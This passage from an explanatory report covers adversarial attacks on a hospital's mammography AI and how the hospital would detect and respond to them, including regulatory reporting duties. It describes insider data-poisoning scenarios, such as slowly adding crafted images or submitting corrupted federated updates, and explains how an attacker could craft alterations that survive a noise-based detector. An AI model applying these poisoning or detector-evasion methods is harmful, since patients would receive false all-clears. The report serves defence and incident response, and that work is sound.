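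A failed fingerprint check immediately warns that a particular scan has changed, but doesn't show why. If every scan starts to fail on the day the hospital installs new compression software, the software is the likely cause. One failure among hundreds of passes is more suspicious, especially if the archive's access log shows that somebody opened and saved the patient's images for no clinical reason. Logs are least useful against people who open images all day as part of their job.

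Once the hospital has a suspicious scan, it can narrow down the cause by running the model again in different ways:

| Check | Drift | Someone altered the scan | Someone poisoned the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the hospital's reference mammograms | Usually passes, because the scans are old | Passes | Fails if the poisoning affects patients in the set, but passes if it needs a hidden mark |
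| Run the model on a fresh copy from the scanner | Same output | Different output, unless the change happened at the scanner | Same output |
| Run the previous version on the suspicious scan | Often the same error | Often the same error, because noise that fools one version can fool another | Different output, if the previous version was clean |

### How an insider can poison a model unnoticed

Poisoning is the hardest of these causes to find. In most of the eight scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues constructed, someone corrupts a model's training data, the developer retrains the model, and its new errors appear to have another cause. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to a hospital archive that feeds a pneumonia model, which then misses pneumonia in particular groups of patients. In another, several hospitals train a pathology model together and one of them submits corrupted updates,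 so the shared model misclassifies rare cancers at all of them. In a third, 200 to 500 recruits visit doctors with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, so that AI note-taking software fills the records with false histories. The other scenarios concern drug recommendations, operating-room schedules, organ allocation, intensive-care triage and a supplier's base model.

The researchers rate their confidence in five of the scenarios as medium and in the other three, including the fake patients, as low. Their estimates of detection time range from 3–6 months for the scheduling system to 3–5 years for organ allocation. These are expert guesses, but the reason for the delay is convincing. An insider who needs 250 images can add five a day for 50 working days. Quality checks look for wrong labels and technical faults, not for images designed to pass them. Nothing goes wrong until the developer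 retrains the model, and by then the insider may have left.

Privacy rules can slow detection further. To spot the fake patients, a hospital would have to compare visits by hundreds of people with no obvious connection. US and EU privacy law allow some such analysis for security, but Abtahi and colleagues argue that most hospitals avoid it for fear of breaking the rules. When hospitals train a model together, the protections that hide each hospital's data also hide which hospital sent the corrupted update. The researchers describe these problems as practical obstacles rather than absolute legal barriers. A hospital can reduce them by agreeing with its privacy officer, before any incident, which logs and outputs staff may compare across patients.

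Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models side by side, learning how often they normally disagree, and investigating when disagreement suddenly rises in one group of patients. Nobody has tested this in a clinic or worked out what it would cost. The hypothetical hospital could try a cheap version by running the model's previous release alongside the current one on a sample of scans each month, although this would fail if both releases had been trained on the same poisoned data. The hospital's own staff can poison the model only if the hospital sends images back to the manufacturer for training, in which case it should record who contributed each image.

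### A detector that adds noise

Software can also look for altered scans. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* tests a simple method that runs the model on a scan, adds faint random noise, and runs the model again. The noise barely changes the output for a genuine scan, because it doesn't push the model in any particular direction. An adversarial alteration is a precise pattern, so the noise disrupts it and the output moves back towards the answer for the unaltered scan. The detector raises an alarm if the output changes by more than a set threshold.

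The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, with three networks and four standard attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, on retinal photographs altered in one step. These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the model's answer. For one chest X-ray model, including them lowered the detection rate to 86.1%. This drop matters less because a failed attack doesn't mislead anyone, but a hospital would still want to know about the attempt.

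The researchers also claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their detector, because noise destroys information. They didn't try one, and the claim is probably wrong. Their attacks stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, so many of the altered images were probably only just past the point of change, and a small disturbance could reverse it. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for an alteration that survives noise. This approach worked against two of the thirteen published defences broken in the audit, *The Odds are Odd* and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which also measured how a model's output responds to random noise.

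The researchers acknowledge that the method is weaker against changes to a whole patch of the image, but they argue that people would easily see such a patch on a medical scan. The radiologists in Pittsburgh missed many of the fake mammograms, however, so a hospital shouldn't count on people noticing a patch.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that someone has altered 1 scan in 10,000, and that a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

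(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

The detector raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. At the noise-based detector's 3.0% false-alarm rate, it would raise more than 300. Real attacks are probably much rarer than 1 in 10,000 at most hospitals, in which case almost every alarm would be false.

The invented hospital could cope with 100 false alarms a year, about two a week, if each took only a few minutes to check. To check an alarm, someone would compare the scan with a fresh copy from the scanner, and a radiologist who hadn't seen the model's output would read the scan. Running the same detector again would help much less, because a genuine scan that sets it off once will probably do so again.

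The hospital can't shut down its service twice a week, so it should start a full response only if the copies differ for no known reason, if alarms cluster, or if other evidence points to an attack. With a 1% false-alarm rate, five alarms among one day's 40 women would happen by chance about once in 20,000 days, though a cluster like that might come from a new scanner rather than an attack.

### The first hours

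Suppose the hospital finds that four mammograms differ from the scanner's copies, and a radiologist reports that the model cleared a woman with an obvious mass. Nobody yet knows who is responsible or how many scans they have altered.

Staff should first protect women still waiting for results. The radiologist on duty should be able to hold every unsent all-clear letter without asking a manager. Otherwise, a woman with cancer could receive a false all-clear while staff are still debating whether the attack is real.

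The imaging safety lead then decides whether to switch to the fallback, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without the model. The second reading adds about 20 minutes a day, so the hospital should switch even if the alarm may well be false. Both radiologists should read copies taken directly from the scanner, because an attacker who has reached the archive may have changed the images radiologists see as well as those the model receives. A hospital with no fallback has to choose between relying on a suspect model and cancelling appointments, which would delay diagnoses.

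Next, the head of IT security takes charge of the evidence. Staff should disconnect the model and not restart, reinstall or update it. They need to save the suspect images as the model received them, their copies in the archive and on the scanner, the model's outputs and version, and the access logs. Some of this can be lost automatically, for example if the scanner deletes old images to free up space or an update replaces the model overnight. Without the evidence, the hospital may never learn what happened, and a patient may be unable to prove a claim for compensation.

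### Finding the affected women

The lead radiologist decides how far back to search, starting from the last date the hospital can show its images were intact. If that was six months ago, about 5,000 women's scans need another reading, which would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. Scans that failed a fingerprint check should come first, then the others that the model cleared. The readers shouldn't see the model's output or the original reading. If someone poisoned the model, the search has to go back to the day that version went into use, because the scans will look genuine.

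Rereading a mammogram helps only if the cancer is still in the image. If an attacker may have erased the cancer from the image and the hospital has no clean copy, the woman needs a new mammogram. A hospital that skips these checks could repair its computers but leave women's cancers undiagnosed until their next screening round.

The imaging safety lead should tell the manufacturer on the first day, without waiting for the search to finish. Other hospitals may use the same model, and if it is poisoned, their patients remain at risk until someone warns those hospitals. The manufacturer has an interest in blaming the hospital's network, and the hospital in blaming the model, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the evidence and consider hiring an independent investigator. Its risk manager should report the suspected attack to regulators, who otherwise can't connect similar incidents at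 different hospitals.

### Telling patients

The medical director should decide which patients to tell and when. A woman whose new reading suggests cancer needs a phone call and an appointment immediately, even if the investigation has barely started. The timing is harder to decide for the others. Writing to 5,000 women on the first day could frighten them over what turns out to be a software fault. If the new readings will take only a week or so, the hospital can reasonably finish them first. If they will take months, it should tell everyone at the start, so that a woman who finds a lump doesn't rely on an all-clear the hospital no longer trusts.

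If someone altered a patient's scan, the hospital should tell her even if the change did her no harm, because the scan is part of her medical record. Its letter should explain what happened, what the new reading found, what the hospital still doesn't know and whom she can call. A vague notice about a "cyber incident" wouldn't tell her whether her result was reliable.

Privacy law may also set deadlines, because an intruder who altered scans has probably seen them. HIPAA generally gives a US hospital at most 60 days after discovering a breach to tell patients, and the EU's data protection law generally gives a hospital 72 hours to tell the regulator. These deadlines apply to privacy breaches, and a patient who may have cancer should be told much sooner than 60 days.

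### Returning the model to service

The person who had the authority to reject the model during validation should decide whether to bring it back, not a manager who needs to clear a backlog. A hospital that rushes this decision could switch the model back on while the attacker still has a working login. If the attacker altered images, the model itself hasn't changed, so a reference test and a short silent run may be enough once the hospital has closed off the route. If the attacker poisoned the model, the hospital needs to replace it with one trained on clean data and fully validate the replacement. If the hospital never finds the cause, it might use the model only to suggest extra findings after a radiologist's own reading.

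### Whom the hospital and manufacturer must notify

The American duties in the table below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the EU deadlines come from Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
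| US manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU manufacturer | A serious incident | National authority | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 for a serious public health threat |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 803* (2021), a US hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to", even without proof that the device was responsible. It may report a malfunction that harmed nobody, but it doesn't have to. If the invented hospital were American and its radiologists caught every cancer that an attacker had hidden from the model, these rules would not require it to report the attack. A private doctor's office has no duty to report under these rules, even after a death.

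The manufacturer must report dangerous malfunctions once it learns of them, which is another reason for the hospital to tell it promptly. If someone has erased the cancer from an image, the manufacturer might argue that the model didn't malfunction when it found none. That argument is weaker when invisible noise fools the model, because the cancer is still in the image.

EU device law covers more near misses because it counts an incident as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm. Manufacturers must report these incidents, while national law determines whether hospitals must too.

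Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI, but for medical devices it limits this duty to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single missed cancer would normally fall only under the medical device rules. A poisoned model that missed more cancers in one ethnic group than in others might also require a report under the AI Act, because it could amount to unlawful discrimination.

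It is also unclear when this duty begins to matter. The 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex do not postpone Article 73, which was due to apply from August 2026. But they postpone until August 2028 the rules that classify medical devices as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little effect on these devices before then. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes draft guidance from the European Commission under which a hospital would have 24 hours to tell the manufacturer about a serious incident. This is a good rule for a hospital to adopt now, as is a ban on altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation before the authorities know.

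### What recall and incident records can show

Recall records show that AI devices sometimes go wrong, but not whether anyone attacked them. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were involved in 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. (A recall may only require a correction, so hospitals don't always have to stop using the device.)

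According to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, researchers sorted recalls of AI-enabled devices into diagnostic or measurement errors, delay or loss of function, physical hazards, biochemical hazards and changes after sale. An attack that hid cancers would most naturally count as a diagnostic error, so the study can't rule out that some recalls involved an attack.

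Databases of adverse events have a similar problem. The FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace its device database, MAUDE, in May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that the change gives the public faster access to reports but doesn't alter what companies must submit. Serious incident reports in Europe must include codes for device problems from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), and the FDA uses IMDRF codes too (Casus Consulting, 2026).

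These codes include broad ones for computer security problems, such as unauthorised access, which would suit a break-in at the archive. They fit less well when a technician uses a valid login to add invisible noise, which a hospital might record only as an incorrect result. The 2026 release added no new terms for device problems (IMDRF, 2026).

The person writing an incident report can record an adversarial cause in the written description, but only if they suspect an attack. The hospital should write "suspected deliberate alteration" even before it has proof, describe how the copies of the scan differed, and give the model's version. It should correct the report if the cause turns out not to be an attack.
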